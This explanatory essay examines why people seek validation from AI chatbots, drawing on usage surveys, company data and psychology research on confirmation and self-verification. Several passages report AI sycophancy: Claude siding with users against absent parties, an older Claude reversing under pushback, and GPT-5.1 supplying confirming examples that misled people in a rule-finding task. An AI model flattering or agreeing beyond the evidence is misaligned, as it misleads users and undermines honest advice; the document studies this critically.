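# Why people seek validation from AI, and how the market rewards it

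## What is validation seeking, and how many people bring it to machines?

Validation seeking means looking for confirmation that one's view, feeling or action is right or understandable. People have long gone to friends, relatives and therapists for it, and some now go to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

A woman might tell a chatbot that her sister missed their father's seventieth birthday for a work trip, that she called her sister selfish in front of the whole family, and that the two have not spoken for a week. She then asks, "Was I wrong?" She might want information, such as how the remark probably sounded to her sister or what tends to mend a rift like this. She might want comfort, because a week of silence hurts regardless of who was at fault. Or she might want agreement that her sister deserved it. She would type the same words in each case, and she may well want a mixture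 without knowing how much of each.

People who seek validation may want comfort or agreement. "I can see why you were hurt" validates a feeling and leaves open who was right, while "You were right to say it" validates the action. Either reply can be appropriate. If the sister had lied about the work trip, an honest friend might take the woman's side too. The problem is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise a user more than the case warrants. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a common form of sycophancy in which Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, despite having only the user's account.

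That is social sycophancy, which means sycophancy about the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim. It is harder to detect than the factual kind. If a model agrees with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an atlas can show the error. There is no such reference for the birthday, and the sister isn't in the conversation to give her account. To detect social sycophancy, Anthropic's researchers used an automatic classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) to assess whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

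### Demand and supply

Those rates describe how Claude responded, not how many users wanted that response. The demand side is what users want from a chatbot, and the supply side is how models come to agree with them.

On the supply side, preference training adjusts a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. If raters like agreement, the model can pick up a habit of agreeing. Companies also run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. These can include retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, such as a day, a week or a month. Users' tastes influence both training and testing, though a company can also counter them, as Anthropic did when it trained newer models against sycophancy.

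Much of the evidence on demand comes from psychology, where researchers often report the size of a result as *d* or *r*. The first compares two groups:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of individuals around their group's average. For example, one group might try an agreeable chatbot and another a blunt one, with both rating how much they would like to use it again on a seven-point scale. If the averages are 5.0 and 4.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, *d* is 0.5. With bell-shaped ratings, about 69% of the agreeable chatbot's users then score above the blunt chatbot's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The groups still overlap so much that a randomly chosen user of the agreeable chatbot gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the blunt one only about 64% of the time.

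The correlation *r* expresses how closely two quantities go together across people, such as loneliness and hours spent with a chatbot. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. At *r* = 0.3, a person in the top half on one measure has roughly a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, here 9%. Many researchers still use labels proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and an *r* of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. These labels are crude, because a small effect on something millions of people do every day can matter more than a large effect on a task done only in a laboratory. A correlation alone doesn't show which of the two things causes the other, if either does.

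### How many people ask for advice or support

Anthropic's guidance study is the most direct count of people asking a chatbot what to do in their personal lives. The researchers drew a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, with questions like "Should I…?", and excluded requests for objective information or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations qualified, or roughly 6%.

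Four subjects accounted for 76% of these conversations: health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Conversations about relationships, like the one about the quarrel between the sisters, therefore make up about seven in every thousand conversations with Claude (12% of 6%).

The researchers also found that 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The remaining 78% may also have had people to ask but not mentioned them. Some users told Claude they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users are not representative of the public, and the Claude model used to classify the conversations may have misclassified some.

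Surveys, which count people instead of conversations, produce larger shares. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, compared with 57% who had used one to search for information.

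Pew asked adults similar questions in February 2026, and the answers varied sharply with age. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of those aged 18 to 29 said they got emotional support or advice from AI, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those older. Using AI for companionship was much less common, at 7% even in the youngest group.

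Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. FingerLakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) noted that Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of the countries. Such samples don't select participants at random, so the percentages may not hold for all young people in those countries.

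On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published the newest figures on ChatGPT, which classify 1 million messages a month from adults on consumer plans. Rijo (2026) analyzed the data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and found that "practical guidance" was the largest category, at 28.1% of messages in September 2026, up from 26.1% in July 2024. A language model sorts the messages by the same written instructions used for OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, from September 2025, so a change of instructions cannot explain the rise.

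### Why the shares disagree

OpenAI's 28.1% and Anthropic's 6% cover different categories, so the nearly fivefold gap does not show that ChatGPT's users ask for life advice more often than Claude's. OpenAI's practical guidance category includes how-to questions, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness, so it counts a student's question about fractions as well as a husband's question about whether to apologize. Tutoring alone made up roughly 10% of all messages in the June 2025 data, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

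Even within one collection of conversations, the measured share depends on how researchers count. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel of Americans, including 3.4 million conversations from adults. When the researchers assigned each conversation one main subject, 10.2% were about health and medicine. When they used a classifier to find every conversation that involved health, including emotional support, the share was 22%. Emotional support made up a fifth of that 22%, or a little over 4% of all conversations.

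The same project shows that counting people can give a much higher figure than counting conversations. Health was the main subject of one conversation in ten, but 49% of the people had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. Similarly, someone who tells a chatbot about a failing marriage once, and otherwise asks it for recipes, would be counted in a poll that asks whether people have "ever" used it for support, but would barely affect the share of messages that seek support.

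Poll results also depend on which population the percentage is taken from. One in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). But only 49% of adults in that survey had used a chatbot at all, as KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported, so the share among people who have used one is about one in five. A broader question gives a higher figure still. In a survey of American adults who use the internet, 27% had significant emotional or social dealings with AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

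Wording probably explains much of the remaining difference between surveys. Pew's figure for American teenagers is 12%, while Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a survey that asked about "personal and relational support" and found 18%. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed "intimate or personal matters" with a chatbot, a phrase broad enough to include a teenager who had asked a single question about acne.

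The highest rankings for emotional uses of chatbots come from "social listening", which tracks public posts rather than sampling users. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a social listening study that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of chatbots two years running. People presumably post more often about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. The report also cites a finding from the UK government's AI Security Institute that around a third of survey respondents had used chatbots for emotional support within a year. That finding deserves more weight than the ranking because it comes from a survey.

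Company data may err in the opposite direction, by understating personal use. OpenAI's published shares leave out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let the company train on their conversations, and it seems plausible that people with private matters to discuss refuse more often.

### Why usage figures are only a ceiling

No survey or message count described here measures how many people want agreement. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that transcripts limit what they can learn about why people seek guidance. In one of their examples, a person asked whether their own text messages were anxious and clingy. This is literally a request for information, but the person could as easily have wanted reassurance. Their later pushback, which led an older version of Claude to reverse itself, is consistent with either motive, because people push back both when they dislike an answer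 and when it is wrong.

The 6% in Anthropic's study is an upper limit on the share of conversations in which people ask for guidance but really want agreement. The true share must be lower, because the 6% includes people asking about medication doses, infant care and credit card debt, many of whom surely want a correct answer. The data don't show how much lower it is.

The limit also applies only to the kind of request the researchers counted. A person who pastes in a short story and asks whether it is any good may want only praise, but OpenAI's classifier would label the message as writing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separately labels as "expressing" messages in which a user voices views or feelings without seeking information or action. Some of these must be bids for validation, and a count of advice requests would miss them.

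Asking users directly gives limited evidence of whether they seek validation. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research center at Elon University, found that 59% of people who use AI for companionship agreed that it gives them the support they need. More than a third of these users also said their bot agrees with them too much, according to the center's report on the same poll (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). For that third, at least, support and agreement are different things. But people may not know their own motives, or may not want to admit to a pollster that they like flattery. Better evidence comes from experiments that offer people an agreeable answer and a disagreeable one and record which they choose.

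## Do people look for information that agrees with them?

On average, people do look for information that agrees with them, by a moderate margin. This tendency to choose information that supports what one already believes or has done is called congeniality bias, and psychologists have measured it with much the same experiment for more than sixty years. Participants first state a view, report a habit such as smoking, or make a decision, such as whether a store should renew its manager's contract. They then choose what to read from a list of articles on that subject, usually shown as titles or short summaries. Half the articles support their position and half contradict it, and the researcher counts the choices on each side. In an early version from 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development and then chose which of two speeches to hear. Most chose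 the one they agreed with.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies of this kind, with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference for agreeable material was *d* = 0.36. Their formula turns that into odds:

odds = exp(1.81 × *d*) = exp(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92

Here exp means raising the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. Suppose 100 people have just bought the same car, and each can read either a review praising it or one criticizing it. With no bias, 50 would read each. At odds of 1.92 to 1, about 66 would read the praise and 34 would still read the criticism.

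Results varied from group to group far more than chance would produce. The bias was larger for religion and values (0.48) and politics (0.46) than for business decisions (0.20). It was 0.36 for personal development and health, the subjects most like those people ask chatbots for advice about. Most participants were university students. The few groups that included other people averaged 0.66, so the overall figure may understate the bias among adults in general.

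### Feeling validated or being correct

Hart and colleagues explain these choices by two competing motives. The defense motive is the wish to protect one's views and actions from challenge, because contradiction is uncomfortable. The accuracy motive is the wish to see things as they are. People may defend a belief because it is pleasant to hold, which economists call belief-based utility. They may also defend a belief because it fits their self-image, even a negative one, which psychologists call self-verification.

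Some people will give up money to avoid the discomfort of reading opposing views. In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions* (Frimer, Skitka and Motyl, 2017), 202 Americans could enter a draw for $10 by reading eight statements opposing their view of same-sex marriage, or a draw for $7 by reading eight statements supporting it. The supporting statements were the choice of 63%, and of 62% in a repeat with 245 new people. They gave up little, since each person had only a chance of winning. The experiment also had no comparison group choosing between neutral texts for the same two prizes, so some of the 63% may have had other reasons for their choice.

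Many of the studies Hart and colleagues pooled also varied the participants' circumstances. The table gives *d* under each condition and, in brackets, how many people in 100 would pick the item that agreed with them if they could read only one.

| What varied | When low | When high |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view or decision | 0.15 (57) | 0.43 (69) |
| Confidence in it | 0.53 (72) | 0.19 (59) |
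| Connection to the person's lasting values | 0.33 (65) | 0.80 (81) |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.11 (55) | 0.69 (78) |
| Quality of the supporting material | −0.01 (50) | 0.55 (73) |

People look for agreement more when they are committed to a position and less when they are confident in it. People become committed by putting effort into a position or having to justify it to others, which gives them more to lose by being wrong. Confident people expect to withstand a challenge, so they have less need to avoid one. The woman who called her sister selfish in front of the whole family has committed herself publicly. If she also worries that she was unfair, her commitment and her doubt both push her toward reassurance.

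The accuracy motive is strongest when the opposing material has an obvious use. People preparing for a debate want to know what the other side will argue. In the 11 groups for which the opposing information was more useful, the bias reversed to −0.39, meaning about 67 people in 100 would choose the item they disagreed with. But the bias was about the same size whether or not the issue affected participants' own outcomes, such as which gift they would receive. This suggests that the woman would be more interested in her sister's side if she were planning a conversation with her than if she were only deciding who was right.

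Factors associated with the defense motive accounted for 13% of the variation in results, and those associated with the accuracy motive accounted for another 7%. Much of what makes people choose one article over another remains unexplained.

### A habit that needs no motive

People can also end up with one-sided information without wanting their idea to be true. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Few people have an emotional stake in such a rule, yet someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would typically propose 8-10-12. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so 8-10-12 fit, and the person grew surer of a rule that was too narrow. Proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake.

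Psychologists use the term "positive test strategy" for this habit of checking cases in which an idea would hold. It is often sensible, as when a person who thinks their keys are in their coat checks the coat. Hart and colleagues left studies of the habit out of their analysis because a positive test can still bring bad news. People who want to know whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask, "Do you enjoy parties?", and the stranger can say no, whereas people who choose an article whose title shows that it supports their view won't be contradicted by it.

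That protection depends on an honest answer, and a sycophantic chatbot weakens it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how even a perfectly logical person could be misled. Suppose someone considers two rules equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers", and only the numbers from 2 to 20 are allowed. Eight triples fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. The person mentions the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. If the person assumes the chatbot drew it at random from all the triples that fit the true rule, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 is 1/8 under the first rule and 1/1,000 under the second. The first rule now looks 125 times as likely, so the person becomes more than 99% sure of it. But a chatbot that picks examples to match the user's guess would have offered 8-10-12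 whichever rule was true, so its reply gives no evidence about which rule is correct.

Batista and Griffiths then ran a version of the puzzle with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and the chatbot supplied a new triple between rounds. With the chatbot's default behavior, 5.9% of participants found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When participants saw random even triples instead, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points, presumably because the new numbers kept contradicting their guesses. The random group also lost more people before the final rating, so the exact size of that fall is uncertain. The puzzle had low stakes, and people may respond differently when they care about the answer.

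### Narrow searches

The wording of a question can lead people to information that agrees with them, just as their choice of articles can. In the "narrow search effect," people's beliefs influence their search terms, the terms bring up one-sided results, and the results leave the beliefs largely intact. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports tests of this effect in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

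In one study, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to find out more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated how far each term leaned toward risks or benefits. The correlation between belief and wording was moderate, at *r* = 0.34. When the researchers assigned the topics, such as nuclear energy or gas prices, the correlations were weaker, from 0.13 to 0.24, and most search terms leaned neither way.

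Only 8% of the people who chose their own food said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the correlation. This suggests habit more than a wish for validation, as far as people's accounts of their motives can be trusted.

To measure how a search's wording affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After using Google, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. Another 774 people read replies from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The groups' beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. In a further study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the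 risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Running a second search did not help, because people did not broaden their terms on their own, but changing the answers did help. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and instructed the chatbot to give either the most relevant answer or a balanced one. The balanced answers led to different beliefs, and people rated them just as useful and relevant. People who mainly wanted agreement would probably have rated them lower. However, Leung and Urminsky caution that the results may not extend to strongly held views, which may well include a view about who ruined a birthday.

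### Leading questions to chatbots

A question to a chatbot can contain an assumption that the reply then accepts. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of social sycophancy, gives the example "How do I approach my difficult coworker?" A reply that suggests tactful phrases accepts that the coworker is difficult. The user may want that confirmed, or may simply have described the problem as they saw it. *FramingQA* (2026) distinguishes this from yielding to social pressure, since the model reasons from an assumption in the question and the user doesn't have to insist on it.

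Leading questions are common in real conversations. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that, in the chats it examined, about 23% of messages asking about medical treatment were leading, in the form "Will this drug work for my condition?" instead of "What would work best?" Many of these questions are reasonable, but when two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, they agreed that 18 asked about inappropriate treatments.

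The effect of wording on the answer depends on the task. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked paired questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers supported the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the figure was 76.2%, so the change in framing lowered agreement by only about four percentage points. The effect was larger in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing one side.

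Models seem easier to sway when no agreed evidence settles the matter. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, each a choice between two defensible options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only yes or no. When the user first announced a choice, as in "I've settled on Luna", agreement that it was the better option rose by an average of 24 points, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with a neutral question, one ending in "right?" often made older models agree more but made many newer ones agree less.

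The newer models were less cautious when users sounded hesitant. They agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with the version ending in "right?" This may be partly because they read "maybe" as asking only whether Luna could be better, but the gap was still 21 points with a wording that limited this reading. Hart and colleagues found that people with low confidence have the strongest preference for information that agrees with them. If these people also phrase their questions tentatively, models may be most likely to agree with the users who most want agreement.

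Other experiments also find that phrasing affects how much AI models agree with users. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with statements in *Ask Don't Tell*. According to Parikh's summary, sycophancy increased as users went from asking to asserting to expressing conviction. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that six models agreed more with a view when the wording nudged them toward it. For judgments about personal disputes, the effect was four times as large in a Mistral model as in Claude Sonnet.

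An AI agent can also repeat the user's narrow search when it looks for evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on document collections with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. Suggesting the right answer before the search generally improved accuracy, while suggesting the wrong one reduced it by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the loss varied widely between models.

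### Does the bias hold in everyday life?

The 43 groups that researchers studied in the field showed the same average bias as the 257 studied in laboratories, *d* = 0.36. This is evidence against the longstanding objection that people are less selective in daily life than in experiments that put two labeled articles in front of them. Audiences do overlap, however. In a 2004 Pew survey that Hart and colleagues cite, 34% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats regularly watched Fox News.

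Field evidence is hard to interpret because what people read depends on what is available as well as what they want. Frimer and colleagues give the example of the 1940 US presidential campaign, when Republicans read mostly pro-Republican material. Their party had also outspent its opponents by more than two to one, so more of that material was available. A chatbot writes its reply in response to the question, so a one-sided question can make the available material one-sided.

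The most relevant everyday evidence is how people phrase their questions. Leung and Urminsky found that between the 2020 US election and the inauguration, the more Republican a state was, the more its Google searches tended to favor "Trump won" over "Biden won" (*r* = 0.53). That correlation is between states, and the link for individuals could be much weaker. Of the 73 most common searches about caffeine, only 26% leaned toward benefits or risks.

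Some chatbot users deliberately avoid leading questions. Bruns (2026), in *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation*, describes a study by Evelyn Jonas of about 50 Germans who were skeptical of nuclear power. They watched a video in favor of it and then researched the subject with ChatGPT. More than half of their prompts were neutral, and few asked for arguments on one side, because participants expected the chatbot to agree with them and wanted to prevent that. They knew that researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than they would be at home. Although their prompts were mostly neutral, they felt less angry and more confirmed in their views afterward.

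## Do people want praise, or to be seen as they see themselves?

For most people, being praised and being seen as they see themselves are much the same. Roughly 70% of people have a positive view of themselves, according to Kwang and Swann's *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (2010), so a compliment pleases them and matches what they already believe. Praise also makes people who think badly of themselves feel better, but they tend to find criticism more believable, and many choose to hear it if they have time to think.

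Someone who has just bought a car enjoys reading an article that says it was a good choice, but people convinced that they are dull company don't enjoy hearing that they are right. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such people want to hear it anyway.

### Praise, confirmation and accuracy

Self-enhancement is the desire to be evaluated favorably. If it determines what people want to hear, everyone should prefer praise, whatever they think of themselves. In 1983 William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a competing motive, self-verification. He argued that people want others to confirm their firmly held views of themselves, including the unflattering ones.

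According to the theory, people want to protect even a low opinion of themselves because they use their self-views to predict how new people will treat them. They form those views largely from how others have treated them. A man who has long believed he is bad at small talk uses that belief to decide which invitations to accept and whom to stand next to at a party. If several people call him charming, he may be pleased, but he also has to wonder what else he has got wrong about himself.

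People also have practical reasons to want others to see them as they see themselves. Colleagues who overestimate someone's charm may ask him to host a client dinner, and the evening may go badly. *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989) argues that people try to correct appraisals that are too high because others will then expect too much of them, and appraisals that are too low because others will patronize them. *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann) gives the extreme case of a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. The man had lost so much of his memory that he no longer knew who he was, and he could not keep up a relationship with anyone.

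A third motive, self-assessment, is the wish to learn the truth about oneself, welcome or not. It should be strongest where people are unsure, because they have the most to learn there. Swann, Pelham and Krull point out that people seek confirmation most for the self-views they are surest of, which is hard to explain as an attempt to reduce uncertainty. Too little research exists on self-assessment to compare it with the other two motives in the same way.

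Self-enhancement and self-verification theories make the same prediction for anyone with a good opinion of themselves. Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister thinks of herself as fair-minded. She would find "You were right to say it" both pleasant and believable. If she thinks of herself as someone who always goes too far, that reply is still pleasant but doesn't fit her view of herself. "You went too far" would fit it, though it would hurt. The two theories predict different preferences only in this second case.

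Self-verification is a preference for being seen as one sees oneself, so praise can be too high to satisfy it. In a 1994 study that Kwang and Swann describe, people with positive self-views felt less close to spouses who rated them poorly, and also to spouses who rated them extremely highly.

### Choosing the critic

Researchers usually test this by letting people choose whom to meet. In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) offered participants two potential partners, one with a favorable impression of them and one with an unfavorable one. People with positive self-views tended to pick the admirer, and people with negative self-views tended to pick the critic.

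Participants also talked into a tape recorder while they decided, because the choice alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. People might pick a critic to feel better indirectly, perhaps by winning the critic over. In the recordings, concern about which evaluator was right about them best explained the choices of people with negative self-views. One person with low self-esteem liked the favorable evaluation but was "not sure that it is, ah, correct", and chose the other evaluator, who "seems to know more about me". People with positive self-views preferred the admirer both because the praise was pleasant and because it matched how they saw themselves.

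The study is better evidence about the reasons for the preference than about its size. Kwang and Swann later calculated that the first of its two experiments, with 81 people, produced small effects for both motives (*r* = 0.13 for verification and 0.14 for enhancement).

In *The Trouble with Change* (1997), Swann counted more than a dozen replications of the basic result. In one of them, participants could avoid both evaluators by joining a different experiment, and they still preferred the evaluator who saw them as they saw themselves. Swann also stresses that people with low self-esteem don't enjoy criticism. They are torn between wanting praise and wanting to be seen as they see themselves.

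The preference is strongest in people whose self-views are very negative. In *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996) let participants choose between favorable and unfavorable feedback about themselves. Among people with clinical depression, 82% chose the unfavorable feedback, compared with 64% of people with low self-esteem who were not depressed. The study was small, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. People whose self-views are only slightly negative generally don't show the preference.

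Most people think well of themselves in some respect, so praise for that quality can satisfy both motives. Swann, Pelham and Krull had 26 students meet in small groups, then gave each student three invented evaluations, supposedly from the others. One praised the student's best quality, one praised their worst quality, and one criticized their worst quality. Of the two evaluators who commented on the weakness, 16 of the 26 students preferred the critic, though a margin that narrow could be chance. Most students preferred praise they could believe. Twenty-two chose the person who had praised their best quality over the critic, and 22 chose that person over the one who had praised their worst quality.

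### Praise works fastest

People can tell immediately that a remark is flattering, but to judge whether it is true, they have to recall how they see themselves and compare. Swann and three colleagues tested this in 1990 by rushing some participants' choice of partner and having others rehearse a phone number while they chose. In both conditions, people with negative self-views tended to choose the partner who admired them over the one who criticized them. According to Swann, those who had been rehearsing the number switched to the critic once they could stop.

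Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found the same with judgments of accuracy. They recruited 46 women who scored in the top or bottom fifth on a scale of social self-esteem and showed each woman two evaluations of her personality, supposedly by graduate students. One was favorable, with ratings averaging 8.3 out of 10, and the other was lukewarm, at 5.0. The women had either 10 or 45 seconds to read both before rating how accurate each one was, from −5 to +5.

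| Self-view and reading time | Favorable evaluation | Lukewarm evaluation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, 10 seconds | 2.18 | −0.91 | 3.09 |
| Negative, 45 seconds | 2.25 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Positive, 10 seconds | 3.50 | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Positive, 45 seconds | 3.36 | −0.64 | 4.00 |

After 10 seconds, the women with negative self-views judged the evaluations much as the other women did. With 45 seconds, they believed the praise no less than before, but they now also believed the lukewarm evaluation. Each group had only about a dozen women, so the numbers are rough.

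A second experiment suggests that people see themselves more as others see them when they can think without distraction. Another 45 women, all with fairly low self-views, rated themselves on qualities such as intelligence and social skill, and a friend of each woman rated her separately. The ratings correlated at 0.71 when the women could concentrate, but only at 0.43 when they had to remember an eight-digit number. The distracted women also rated their social and artistic abilities higher than their friends did.

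### Spouses and dating couples

Outside the laboratory, what people want seems to depend on how secure the relationship is. *Embracing the Bitter “Truth”* reports that people with negative self-views were more committed to their marriage when their spouse thought poorly of them than when their spouse thought well of them. The 1994 study compared married and dating couples. For married people, intimacy correlated with being seen as they saw themselves (*r* = 0.30 for verification, 0.00 for enhancement), while for dating couples it correlated with being seen favorably (*r* = 0.00 for verification, 0.19 for enhancement).

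Kwang and Swann attribute the difference to the risk of rejection. A dating partner who notices someone's faults may leave, which would end any chance of being understood in that relationship. A spouse has usually already made a commitment, so a remark about the same faults is less threatening, and may even be reassuring because it shows that the spouse knows whom they married.

A 1999 experiment by Rudich and Vallacher supports this. When participants could see that the critical evaluator was likely to reject them, those with negative self-views no longer preferred that evaluator to the admiring one. They were even keener on the admiring one than people with positive self-views were.

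### How the two motives compare

Kwang and Swann pooled the studies that had measured both motives. The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because the two motives correspond to different statistical effects. Enhancement is a "main effect", meaning the overall preference for praise, averaged over everyone. Verification is an "interaction", meaning the extent to which that preference depends on a person's self-view:

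enhancement = average of the two groups' gaps

verification = gap for people with positive self-views − gap for people with negative self-views

In Hixon and Swann's table, the women who had 10 seconds show an enhancement effect of 3.21 points and a verification effect of only 0.24. For those who had 45 seconds, the effects are 2.54 and 2.92. Although verification is the larger effect at 45 seconds, the women with negative self-views still rated the praise as slightly more accurate than the lukewarm evaluation. A verification effect can therefore appear even when people with negative self-views prefer praise, if they prefer it by less than people with positive self-views do.

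Kwang and Swann converted each study's results to *r*, which puts the two effects on roughly the same scale. If the studies had similar numbers of people with positive and negative self-views, subtracting one effect from the other gives a rough idea of which way people with negative self-views leaned. The last column of the table shows this estimate, which does not come from the paper.

| What researchers measured | Studies | Enhancement | Verification | Likely lean of people with negative self-views |
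|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about feedback, such as its accuracy | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Toward criticism |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Toward praise |
| Choosing or seeking feedback | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | About even |
| Relationship quality, higher risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | Toward praise |
| Relationship quality, lower risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | Toward criticism |

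The figures for seeking feedback are the most relevant to what people ask chatbots for, and they are best read as a tie. Kwang and Swann report that verification was significantly stronger, but their test appears to treat each of the 1,624 participants as a separate measurement of the difference between the motives. Counting each of the 19 studies once, with the reported spread, gives a margin of error of about 0.12 on either side of the 0.03 difference. This method also makes verification's lead in people's thoughts uncertain, but not enhancement's lead in their feelings.

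The two motives tied overall, but which was stronger depended on the task. When people had to choose which feedback to see, verification was stronger (0.32, against 0.18 for enhancement). When they only rated how much they would like to see each kind, enhancement was stronger (0.41, against 0.27 for verification). People apparently find it easier to say they would enjoy a compliment than to choose it over feedback that seems truer.

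The relationship results also need some caution. Kwang and Swann decided which studies involved a high risk of rejection when the results were already available. They classed studies of marital satisfaction as high-risk when the ratings concerned qualities such as warmth, reasoning that a spouse who finds someone cold may be about to leave. That is plausible, but without it the contrast between marriage and dating would be less clear, because husbands and wives in those studies were happier when their partners thought highly of them. One study of dating commitment also found a very large verification effect (0.88), where the theory predicts little or none.

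### The case that praise comes first

Some psychologists hold that self-enhancement is the stronger motive and usually overrides other motives. In 2008 Constantine Sedikides and Aiden Gregg called it a cornerstone of psychological activity. Supporters of this view can cite a great many studies in which people take credit for success, blame circumstances for failure, and rate themselves above average.

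Much of that literature can't settle the question, because the researchers never measured what participants thought of themselves. If 70% of participants had positive self-views, a preference for praise could equally be a preference for confirmation. Kwang and Swann raise this objection to Sedikides (1993), the article reviewers most often cite as evidence that enhancement dominates. Only one of its six studies measured self-views, and in that study the effects of enhancement (0.50) and verification (0.46) were nearly equal. Studies that didn't measure self-views can't count as evidence for verification either.

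Feelings support the enhancement side better than choices do. If people with negative self-views feel better after praise, then perhaps they want praise and choose critics out of caution or a sense of what is proper. Kwang and Swann reply that feelings are no better a guide to what people want than choices are. They add that praise may feel good because it so often comes before something else people want, such as a job offer or a new friend.

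Ashokkumar and Swann describe a 2013 experiment in which people with negative self-views responded to positive feedback with blood pressure changes, facial expressions and posture typical of someone under threat. When the feedback was negative, they showed the kind of arousal typical of someone taking on a challenge. In another study, people with low self-esteem reported feeling anxious after a success. Praise may both lift such people's mood and unsettle them.

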